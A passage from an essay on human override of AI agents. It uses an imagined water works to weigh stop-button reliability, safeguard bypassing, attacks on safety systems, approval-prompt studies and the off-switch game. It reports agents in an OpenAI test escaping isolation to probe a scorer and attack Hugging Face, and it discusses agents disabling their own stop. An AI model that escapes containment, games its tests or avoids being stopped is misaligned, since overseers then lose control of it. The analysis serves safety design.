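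The difficulty with a rarely used button is that nobody can see whether it still works. Suppose it develops disabling faults at a constant average rate λ, and a test every *T* hours finds and repairs them. At a time *t* after a test, the chance that the button is dead is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is very close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. The chance climbs from zero just after one test to λ*T* just before the next. If a demand is equally likely at any moment in between, the average chance of meeting a dead button is

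(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2.

If λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one fault in 57 years, and the test is yearly, so that *T* is 8,760 hours, the average is about 0.0088, just inside level 2. The town could expect a failed button to cause a missed stop about once in 230 years.

That figure holds only if the yearly test finds every fault. If the test misses one fault in ten, and those faults stay hidden for ten years, the average rises to 0.9λ*T*/2 + 0.1λ(10*T*)/2, or about 0.017, which is only level 1. A technician who presses the button and sees a lamp light up has tested only the wire to the lamp. To test the stop, someone has to press it while the agent is sending commands and check what the dosing pumps do. The badly adjusted escalator brake likewise passes a test when the escalator is empty.

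The 0.0088 figure also excludes design errors, so it covers faults such as corroded contacts but not software bugs. The IEC draft acknowledges that engineers can't in general quantify the probability of design errors. It instead requires careful development methods, and lets a team that has followed them all claim to have met its target, which is a reasonable compromise.

The button's rating also leaves out the operator. With the earlier, invented 0.3 chance that nobody acts in time, the chance of a missed stop is about 0.31 per demand, or one every six or seven years. The IEC draft states that a person can be part of a safety system, but that it doesn't consider the related human-factor requirements in detail. An engineer could therefore certify the button at level 2 even though the chance of a missed stop is about thirty times the town's target.

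ISO calls the emergency stop a complementary measure, which designers must not use as a substitute for other safeguards. The water works should therefore have an automatic dose limiter that does not depend on the agent or the operator. If the limiter also fails on 0.0088 of demands, independently of the human stop, both would fail on about 0.0027 of demands, and the town would see an unchecked overdose about once in 750 years. For a hazard that a simple limiter can recognise, fitting one would help far more than improving the button.

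### Keeping the stop separate

A stop that shares a part with the system it stops can fail along with it. Safety controllers in process plants therefore work independently of the controllers that run the process. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the industrial-security company Dragos, describes a widely used safety controller with three processors that run the same logic and vote on each result. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service, so a random error in one processor can't cause a wrong decision. Dragos adds that plants often make the safety system less independent of normal control to save money. Sharing a network between the two reduces wiring and lets operators see the safety system's readings on their usual screens.

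At the water works, the strictest reading of this rule would keep AI out of the stop path. The IEC draft divides AI software into three classes. The standard applies to the first class as it stands, and to the second with additional requirements. The third class is roughly the AI that engineers can't verify by any established method, and for this class integrity levels apply only to the hardware it runs on. A language model would probably fall into the third class, in which case an engineer couldn't assign an integrity level to a stop that depends on the agent recognising and obeying a stop order.

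A team also can't avoid this work by claiming that the agent will rarely make a dangerous error. According to Kenexis, a safety consultancy, IEC 61511 does not allow analysts to assume that a normal control system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in eleven years. If the agent's vendor claimed one dangerous error per century, the town would expect two demands in 200 years, and a stop that failed half the time would meet the target. Under the limit, the team has to plan for about 17 demands in the same period, and the stop may fail on no more than 6% of them. The limit predates AI agents, but it seems even more sensible for a system whose error rate nobody has measured over a decade.

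### Bypasses

Suppose technicians disconnect the stop 5% of the time, perhaps because it trips whenever they update the agent's software. During those hours it fails with certainty, so the chance of failure on demand becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0088 ≈ 0.058.

The stop has dropped to level 1, although the hardware is as good as before. Testing it monthly instead of yearly would reduce the hardware's share to 0.0007, but the total would still be 0.051. To stay within level 2 with yearly tests, the stop can be out of action for only about eleven hours a year.

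The 5% is invented, but bypassing is common in factories. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) studied it in Germany with two questionnaires. One asked roughly 1,000 workplace-safety experts for a general assessment, and the other recorded the details of tampering on about 200 machines. According to HVBG, the federation of accident insurers that published the study, the experts estimated that at least 37% of stationary industrial machines had their protection bypassed, either permanently or temporarily. Most of the machines in the detailed cases were recent and carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that they met European rules. Some suppliers had explained how to defeat the protection and provided the tools.

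EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports a later German survey of 840 company safety specialists, conducted between the end of 2019 and the summer of 2022. The specialists estimated that more than a quarter of machines were affected by tampering, and that it caused about 10,000 injuries a year. The survey also found a statistically significant link between accidents and managers' tolerance of tampering. The two surveys asked different people, and both figures are experts' estimates, so they are not good evidence that bypassing fell from 37% to about 25%. In Britain, the safety regulator HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* found that both managers and operatives regarded defeating the interlocks on computer-controlled machine tools as normal, though HSE warns that the sample was small.

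These surveys report the share of machines that have a bypass, but the formula uses the share of time a bypass is active. If 37% of machines have a bypass and each bypass is active for one hour in seven, the average machine is bypassed about 5% of the time, but none of these sources reports how long bypasses last. Most of the devices were probably guards and interlocked doors, which get in the way every day. A stop button gets in the way only when it trips falsely, so people may bypass it less. The approval prompt is more like a guard door because it interrupts every large change.

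People bypass protection for practical reasons. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* lists 72 incentives, which safety staff at four companies rated for their own machines. These include safeguards that slow the work, block the view or trip without cause, and managers who tolerate or order tampering. At one company, safety staff noted that workers could not do any of the eight tasks assessed without removing the safeguard. At another, workers programming a robot by hand were highly likely to bypass an emergency stop that also tripped when somebody opened the enclosure. Four companies are too few to show how common these problems are, but telling the robot programmers to be more careful would clearly not have solved their problem.

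A better solution is to design a safe way to work without the protection. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a mode for running a machine with a protective device disabled must disable all other modes. It must also allow dangerous functions only under reduced risk and only while somebody holds down a control. At the water works, a maintenance mode could let the agent read the sensors but not send commands, so technicians could disconnect the stop for as long as they liked.

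Engineers can also wire the stop so that a healthy circuit carries a constant signal, and losing the signal stops the agent. Perez notes that this is common practice in process plants, although IEC 61511 doesn't require it. A corroded contact or a forgotten disconnection then causes a false stop, which everybody notices, instead of a missed stop years later. But this wiring also causes more false stops, which are one of the 72 incentives to bypass. A team that chooses it should count its false stops and fix their causes so that technicians don't bypass the stop.

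### The assumption behind the average

All these figures assume that the stop is no more likely to be broken when someone needs it than at any other time. This assumption comes from the phrase "equally likely at any moment" in the derivation. It is often wrong even without an attacker. A flood can contaminate the river and short-circuit the button on the same night. An overloaded server can make the agent behave erratically and also block the command to stop it.

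Bypasses violate the assumption most often, because people disconnect a stop when they are changing something, which is also when things go wrong. If a demand is five times as likely during a bypassed hour as during a normal one, the 5% of hours that are bypassed contain 21% of the demands. The chance of failure on demand then rises to about 0.22, which is too high for any safety integrity level. The table lists the results for the same button.

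| Condition of the stop | Chance of failure on demand | Level by that figure |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly test, no bypass | 0.0007 | 3 |
| Yearly test, no bypass | 0.0088 | 2 |
| Yearly test that misses one fault in ten for ten years | 0.017 | 1 |
| Monthly test, bypassed 5% of the time | 0.051 | 1 |
| Yearly test, bypassed 5% of the time | 0.058 | 1 |
| Yearly test, bypassed 5% of the time, demands five times as likely during a bypass | 0.22 | None |

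Safety engineers look for shared causes. They separate cables, use different power supplies, and bring in a second operator while a protection is out of service. These measures work against floods and careless scheduling, but less well against someone who wants the failure and the emergency to coincide. An attacker who disables the stop and then causes the overdose raises the probability of a missed stop towards 1, whatever the value of λ.

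### Deliberate failures

The makers of Triton, the malware in the Saudi petrochemical plant, prepared for the first half of such an attack. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), the intruders had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers. The controllers then detected invalid code, causing an accidental shutdown that exposed the intruders.

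Jeffries and colleagues report that the plant hadn't properly separated the safety network from the others, and Dragos adds that the controller's physical key switch was in the position that permits reprogramming. Either lapse could easily look harmless to a team concerned with random faults, since the key's position, for example, doesn't affect whether a contact corrodes. Three voting processors offer little protection against an intruder, because voting exposes a processor that disagrees with the others, and all three would agree if the intruder gave them the same altered logic.

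Jeffries and colleagues write that the plant's main support for its safety system also couldn't at first identify the shutdowns as a security problem. The company called in specialists only after repeated failures, and they found the intruders. This is one case, but it is fairly direct evidence that a discipline's habits affect what its members notice. People who expect safety equipment to fail through faults will investigate faults, which gives the attacker time to try again.

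Dragos argues, in support of the safety engineers, that an intruder who has defeated a safety controller's security has not necessarily defeated the plant's safety, so long as the controller still fails towards the safe state. To cause physical damage, the attacker also needs detailed knowledge of the process and a way past the relief valves and other layers of protection. Forcing a shutdown is much easier. By that reasoning, teams modelling threats to a fail-safe stop should expect attackers to cause more false stops than missed ones.

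Polish railways had a series of such false stops in August 2023. Any train or signal post can broadcast a radio signal that brakes all trains within a small radius. This is a good design by the rules for emergency stops, because it needs one action and no permission, but the system doesn't check who is sending the signal. Notes from Poland (2023) reports that unauthorised signals delayed more than twenty services in the north-west one night. Prosecutors charged two men, one of them a police officer, with stopping trains three times in the north-east that Sunday. A security website called the incidents a prank, while a deputy interior minister saw them as an attempt to destabilise the country before an election. The railway operator said that passengers were in no danger.

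For a safety engineer, the braking system worked, since every train that received the signal stopped. But the railway also carries weapons to Ukraine, as The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023) points out, so somebody might well want to stop trains. The article reports that Poland had promised that by 2025 it would move mostly to encrypted radios that check the sender.

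Repeated false stops can lead people to bypass the stop function, so that the machine keeps running when it should stop. BSI's *Safety of machinery security aspects related to functional safety*, guidance from the British standards body, gives the example of an attack that interrupts a machine's work and results in somebody bypassing its safety function. If an outsider could trigger the stop at the water works every night, the staff might disable it themselves after a few weeks.

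In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a similar warning about the radio link between the front of a train and a device at its rear that can apply the brakes. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) rates the link's authentication as weak. The link uses a checksum, which works well against garbling by radio noise, presumably the threat its designers had in mind, but doesn't prove who sent a message. An attacker near the track could bring a train to a sudden stop or cause its brakes to fail. When CISA last revised the advisory, in September 2025, it knew of no public case of such an attack. The weakness is in the shared protocol, and Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says it plans no software fix. The railways' trade association is pursuing new equipment instead.

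### Security in the safety standards

Safety standards now cover deliberate attacks. Since 2016, IEC 61511 has required "a security risk assessment" to identify the vulnerabilities of a plant's safety system, and a design that is resilient to them, according to *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*. exida's *How Secure Is Your Safety Instrumented System* says the assessment must describe the devices it covers, including anything connected to the safety system, and the threats to them, including deliberate attacks. The requirement is still current, since the collection of these standards that IEC (2026) published in February contains the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment.

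The standard first included this clause in an edition published the year before Triton was discovered, so having the rule on paper wasn't enough. The guidance may be part of the difficulty, because the three documents the standard refers readers to run to 479 pages and, according to the same paper on the security requirements, contain no concise instructions.

The general standard, IEC 61508, is changing more cautiously. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and it is still listed as in development. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the edition sets its own security requirements only for the hazard and risk analysis, and refers to separate security standards for the later stages. The IEC draft required teams to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions, but explicitly left precautions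 against unauthorised people outside the standard.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation goes further by requiring control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software against accidental and intentional corruption.

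These changes count against the simplest version of the claim that an owner's methods determine which cells of the grid get filled, because a safety team that follows current standards will write something in the outsider's row. The quality of that entry depends on whether the team brings in people who know how attackers work. Attacks don't occur at a constant rate, so the team can list a forged stop order as a hazard but can't add it to λ*T*/2.

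## Analysing the override as a usability feature

The safety calculation for the water works used an invented 0.3 chance that nobody acts in time. Usability specialists try to measure that chance instead. They describe the operator's task and look for points where a person could fail. They then build prototypes designed to prevent those failures and test them with the people who will do the job.

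### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring a system and intervening in it. A usability team can split these two tasks into four steps and ask how a real operator might fail at each. The team should watch a few night shifts first, because some of what the operator does, such as spending part of each hour outside checking filters, probably isn't in the manual. The table shows what the team might find at the water works.

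| Step | Possible failure | Change to try in a prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The approval prompt appears while the operator is outside | A signal on a portable device |
| Understanding | The prompt gives a pump setting but not the resulting chlorine level | The predicted level, next to the permitted range |
| Deciding | The operator suspects a fault but fears cutting off the town's water | A label by the stop button explaining what will keep running |
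| Acting | The operator hits the neighbouring button, which silences the alarm | More distance between the two buttons |

Even a simple approval prompt has many possible designs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists six design choices, including what the user approves, how much each approval covers, and which answers the user can give. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such prompts. They recommend showing whether an action can be undone, and letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. With the second option, an operator who refuses a tenfold dose could also stop the agent from proposing a ninefold one a minute later.

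The test has to include harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, since someone who refuses everything will catch every danger. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separates two quantities that a single score would mix up. Sensitivity, *d*′, is how well a reviewer can tell bad requests from good ones. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before refusing. If *H* is the share of dangerous requests that people refuse, *F* is the share of harmless ones they refuse, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

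*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of data these formulas need. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about an AI agent's requests, half of which were malicious. In one scenario, the user has said that an auditor may see only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor an innocently named file that it built from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

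People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 32.5% when they saw the user's instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. A screen that used the same facts to state the consequence reduced this to 24.2%, although the improvement over the log could be due to chance. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.3% with the conventional prompt to 14.2% with the consequence screen. When everyone's decisions are pooled, *d*′ rises from about 1.3 to 1.8, meaning that people better distinguished unsafe requests from harmless ones, and *c* falls from about 0.75 to 0.19, meaning that they also became more willing to refuse.

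The water works could have the same problem with a series of small changes. If the agent raises the dose ten times in one night, each time by an amount it may add on its own, no single step looks alarming. A prompt should therefore show the total change since the last human decision. Reading it takes time, but an operator who sees two prompts a night has enough. In the experiment, the median decision took 33 seconds with the consequence screen and 16 seconds with the conventional prompt.

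### How automation changes the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why the operator of an automated plant is poorly placed to intervene when something goes wrong. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms are therefore needed to detect rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

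She also observed that operators won't monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. This is close to what later researchers call automation bias, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes as a particular problem with highly reliable systems. The operator at the water works may therefore check a more reliable agent less carefully, so the team can't assume that the vigilance it measured before launch will last.

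Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from too many false or trivial alarms. Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators more than it helped them. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alerts in hospitals can lead clinicians to dismiss alerts out of habit and miss the true ones. Removing alarms helps an operator with alarm fatigue, but not one with automation bias, who trusts the agent too much.

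Loss of skill affects what happens after the stop. Manual control deteriorates without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be good at running it by hand. Operators also need to understand what the plant is currently doing, and Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to work this out. The safe state at the water works gives the operator a few hours, which is enough to understand the plant's condition but not to relearn the job. There are early signs of the same problem with AI. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students who used coding agents did better on the initial task but understood the code less well.

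Bainbridge first suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and otherwise training them on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies too. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training. A water works that uses its stop once every two years is an example, and its managers will probably find the training budget hard to justify.

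But operators don't always defer to machines. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the plant to manual control. Strauch, in a later paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, credits her with predicting problems that have since led to accidents.

### A stop that people will use

An operator may notice a problem, understand it, know where the emergency stop button is and still not press it. Herrmann attributes this partly to the expensive interruption and slow restart that an emergency stop can cause, so people tend to let the process run or find a way around the problem.

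Suppose an operator thinks there is a chance *q* that the agent is making a dangerous mistake. A needless stop costs *C*, and a needed one prevents harm *L*. Stopping is worthwhile if *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which means

*q* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If the harm from failing to stop an agent is nine times the loss from a needless stop, the operator should stop it once there seems to be a 10% chance that it will cause that harm. If a less disruptive kind of stop cuts the loss to a tenth, the threshold falls to about 1%. But an operator who expects to be blamed for a needless stop, and not for failing to stop, may wait until they are almost certain. Managers can lower that operator's threshold without changing the equipment by never penalising a stop made in good faith.

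Herrmann's simpler alternative is a temporary intervention, such as pausing the self-parking car. He also gives the example of the brake assistant in trucks, which can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch it off in such places and forget to switch it on again. With a button that suspended the assistant for a set time, then restored it and notified the driver, they would not have to remember. Engineers could also use repeated presses at the same junctions to identify what to change permanently.

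At the water works, a pause button could hold the dose at the fixed ratio for thirty minutes while the operator checks a suspicious reading. A false alarm would then do almost no harm. But the pause is dangerous if the operator finds a real fault and is still dealing with it when the thirty minutes end, because the agent will resume sending commands without a reset. The plant therefore needs both a pause button and an emergency stop, and they should look different enough that a frightened operator can't confuse them. Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels of mental effort, with pausing as the easiest, but he derived the ranking from theory, so the team would still have to test it on its own operators.

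### What people approve

Users of coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, answer far more approval prompts than any plant operator. In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*), and in August that they accepted 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). The rise could mean that users had become less careful, or that the agent was making safer requests.

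Anthropic also tested reviewers directly, in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor and a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A classifier, here a language model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

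These testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so 13.6% may be too low for developers at work. Anthropic also sells the product that did well in the comparison. Other experiments have produced much higher figures. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user asked for. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven.

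| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence screen | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

People did worst where bad requests were rarest, as Bainbridge would have expected. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the meaning of "bad" differed. In Yan's experiment, 88% of these reviewers let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was unauthorised but hardly dangerous, and only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Still, a team that fills half its test with dangerous requests should expect its operators to do worse on the job than in the test. At the water works,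 where a demand comes every two years, Anthropic's result is probably more relevant, and using it would raise *h*, the chance that nobody acts, from the invented 0.3 to 0.86.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions closely. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the risk didn't seem to help either, since 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. These are self-reports, and developers who knew of a problem may use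 agents more, although the gap persisted when Wu and colleagues adjusted for usage.

Uninformative prompts are part of the reason user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fall into both groups. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

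Many users have stopped answering prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, much as factory workers bypass machine guards. Experienced users skip manual approval more often but keep some control by interrupting the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis from February 2026, in which new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, that share exceeded 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of the agent's work steps.

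Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Most interruptions don't concern danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Wu and colleagues found in a survey that 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Users do stop an agent when stopping takes little effort and they can resume at once, but correcting mistakes as they appear doesn't protect against a command that deletes a database in a second.

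### Is a prompt that everyone approves useless?

It is tempting to infer from a 97% approval rate that nobody reads the prompts. The approval rate alone can't show this. If a share *d* of prompts is dangerous, the share that people refuse is

*dH* + (1 − *d*)*F*.

If 30 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the rest. A reviewer who refuses 3% of prompts at random also refuses about 30, but only about one of them is dangerous. Both reviewers have an approval rate of 97%.

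Hospitals have had the same difficulty with computer alerts. Clinicians "override" an alert when they dismiss it and carry on, which is almost the opposite of a human override of AI. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites dismissal rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. Some dismissals are sensible. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors dismissed a blood-pressure alert in 59.6% of cases, most often because they planned to measure the pressure again. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore warns managers against relying on a single override rate.

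Override rates also vary with the clinical setting and the force of the alert. According to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, emergency staff dismissed 4% of alerts about how a patient's genes affect certain painkillers, while staff in family and internal medicine dismissed 52%. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders about 1%. The reminders seem to have offered little protection, but the hospital used different levels for different kinds of problem, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the level.

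To test whether a prompt works, a team has to insert dangerous requests and count the refusals, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's results suggest that routine command prompts work poorly, though even a poor reviewer has some value if the harm is great enough. If a dangerous request came every two years, an operator who caught 13.6% of them would prevent an overdose about once in 15 years. The same Anthropic users who refuse 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may reject plans because they dislike them rather than because the plans are dangerous, but they are evidently reading them. A water works might therefore benefit more from having an operator approve the night's dosing plan once than approve twenty single changes.

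### Replacing the person with a classifier

Anthropic drew a different conclusion and made the classifier the default. It announced the change for several subscription plans in August 2026. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in this "auto mode", according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

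The main gain is consistency, since the classifier's block rate in Anthropic's test stayed the same however long the session lasted. In the 1,053 cases, it blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked six that it allowed. Using both would have caught 943 commands instead of the classifier's 937, an improvement of about half a percentage point. If human and machine errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They caught six, which suggests that those commands were also harder for people to catch.

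In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier had wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere between roughly 9% and 30%. In most of these misses, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Human reviewers at least know what they meant, and that knowledge is the main thing lost without them. Anthropic conceded that for someone who checks every action carefully, the switch is "arguably a regression".

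Evidence from real use also favours the classifier, but less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier let through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that it resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

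It matters a great deal whether the classifier refuses an action or only passes it to a person. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model screened the agent's actions and sent all seven unauthorised ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. These participants faced ten prompts instead of 18, yet blocked no more than the people who had to approve everything. In a third version, people wrote their own rules in advance, mostly chose "ask me", and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three versions, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference.

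Once a classifier makes the decision, the approval is no longer a human override. The water works would still have its stop button, but the person meant to press it would have even less contact with the agent's work. For hazards as simple as an excessive dose, a conventional limiter is easier to verify than a language model. A classifier could be useful for more unusual combinations of small changes, provided it can block them. The few decisions that would be hard to reverse should stay with a person who has time to read them. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

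### What a user study leaves out

A usability team will fill in the grid's row for tired and misled operators better than either of the other teams. It will also explain many bypasses, because it watches what people do when a safeguard gets in their way. But it is likely to leave the random-fault row empty, because a prototype stop button is often just a picture on a screen, without the electrical contacts that can corrode in a physical button.

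User studies also tend to assume that the display is accurate. Hossain and colleagues say that their experiment did, and they separately tested whether their monitoring software could detect the consequences it was supposed to display. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For the rest, the operator would see an easy-to-read screen that lacked the crucial fact. An attacker who alters the sensor readings at the water works can also exploit good design, because people act faster and more confidently on a false reading when it is easy to understand. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people working with agents that an attacker had turned against them, and found that awareness of the risk often didn't lead people to protect themselves.

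Coercion is harder still to observe, because volunteers in a usability laboratory are not under threat. An operator whose family is in danger may notice the prompt, understand it and approve it without hesitation, which is a success by the usual measures of speed and ease of use.

Rare failures take many more trials to measure than common ones. If a confusing label misleads half of all operators, a test with five people has a 97% chance of revealing it. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss no more than one demand in a hundred, a team needs about 300 independent trials, even if nobody fails. With eight operators and one surprise exercise each per year, that would take more than 37 years. Running the exercises more often would teach the operators to expect them, so the exercises would no longer measure their vigilance on an ordinary night. Bainbridge also warned that operators would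 stop trusting the computer if it were made to appear to fail more often than it does.

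## Treating the AI itself as an adversary

An AI agent can affect whether its own stop button works. The water-works agent runs commands on some of the computers that carry the stop order, and it writes much of what the operator reads before deciding whether to press the button. The three analyses so far treat it rather like an escalator, which may do harm but doesn't interfere with being stopped.

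### Error, side effect and avoidance

Suppose the agent misreads a faulty chlorine sensor and raises the dose tenfold. This is an ordinary error, and the operator's stop button works as well as it would against any other faulty controller.

Suppose a technician asks the agent to free up memory on an overloaded plant computer. The agent finds a program that has been idle for two years and shuts it down, but that program was listening for the stop button. The agent has disabled the button as a side effect of its task, and it could have done so without reasoning about the button at all.

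In avoidance, the agent shuts down the same program because a stop would keep it from finishing its work. This looks identical to a side effect, so the team has to ask whether the agent would still have shut the program down if the program had served some other purpose. If so, the shutdown was a side effect. The distinction matters because protecting that program prevents the side effect, but an agent that chooses actions for their effect on the stop may find another way to disable the stop.

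Any goal that takes time to reach gives an agent some reason to avoid being switched off, even if the agent has no fear of death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a remark by co-author Stuart Russell that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

An incident in July 2026 shows that agents can escape containment while pursuing a task. According to Perez, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents.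 Nothing in this account suggests that the agents were trying to avoid a shutdown.

None of the three disciplines began by addressing side effects or avoidance. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) divides harmful behaviour by AI agents into three categories that help explain why. In misuse, somebody has given the agent malicious input or tampered with it. In malfunction, the situation is harmless but the agent is unreliable. In misalignment, the situation is harmless and the agent is reliable, but it acts against human values. Security developed to deal with misuse, and safety engineering to deal with malfunction. An agent that competently shuts down the wrong program fits neither category, because nobody attacked it and nothing in it broke.

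Security teams come closest to treating the AI itself as an adversary, but under STRIDE they classify an agent with stolen credentials the same way as any other attacker who has them. Safety engineers are used to hazards that don't adapt to safeguards, such as steam pressure behind a relief valve. Usability specialists study the operator's mistakes and usually assume that the designers, rather than the AI, control what the screen shows.

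### The off-switch game

AI researchers were the ones who asked what an AI might gain by keeping people from stopping it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the question as a game between a person and a robot. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it isn't sure whether the action would.

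Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore expects to gain 4 by leaving its off switch alone instead of acting at once.

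Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. With a perfectly rational person, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would turn out well or badly, because the person's decision provides information. That information doesn't help a robot that is already certain, so even a small chance of human error makes deferring the worse choice.

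People do err. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε.

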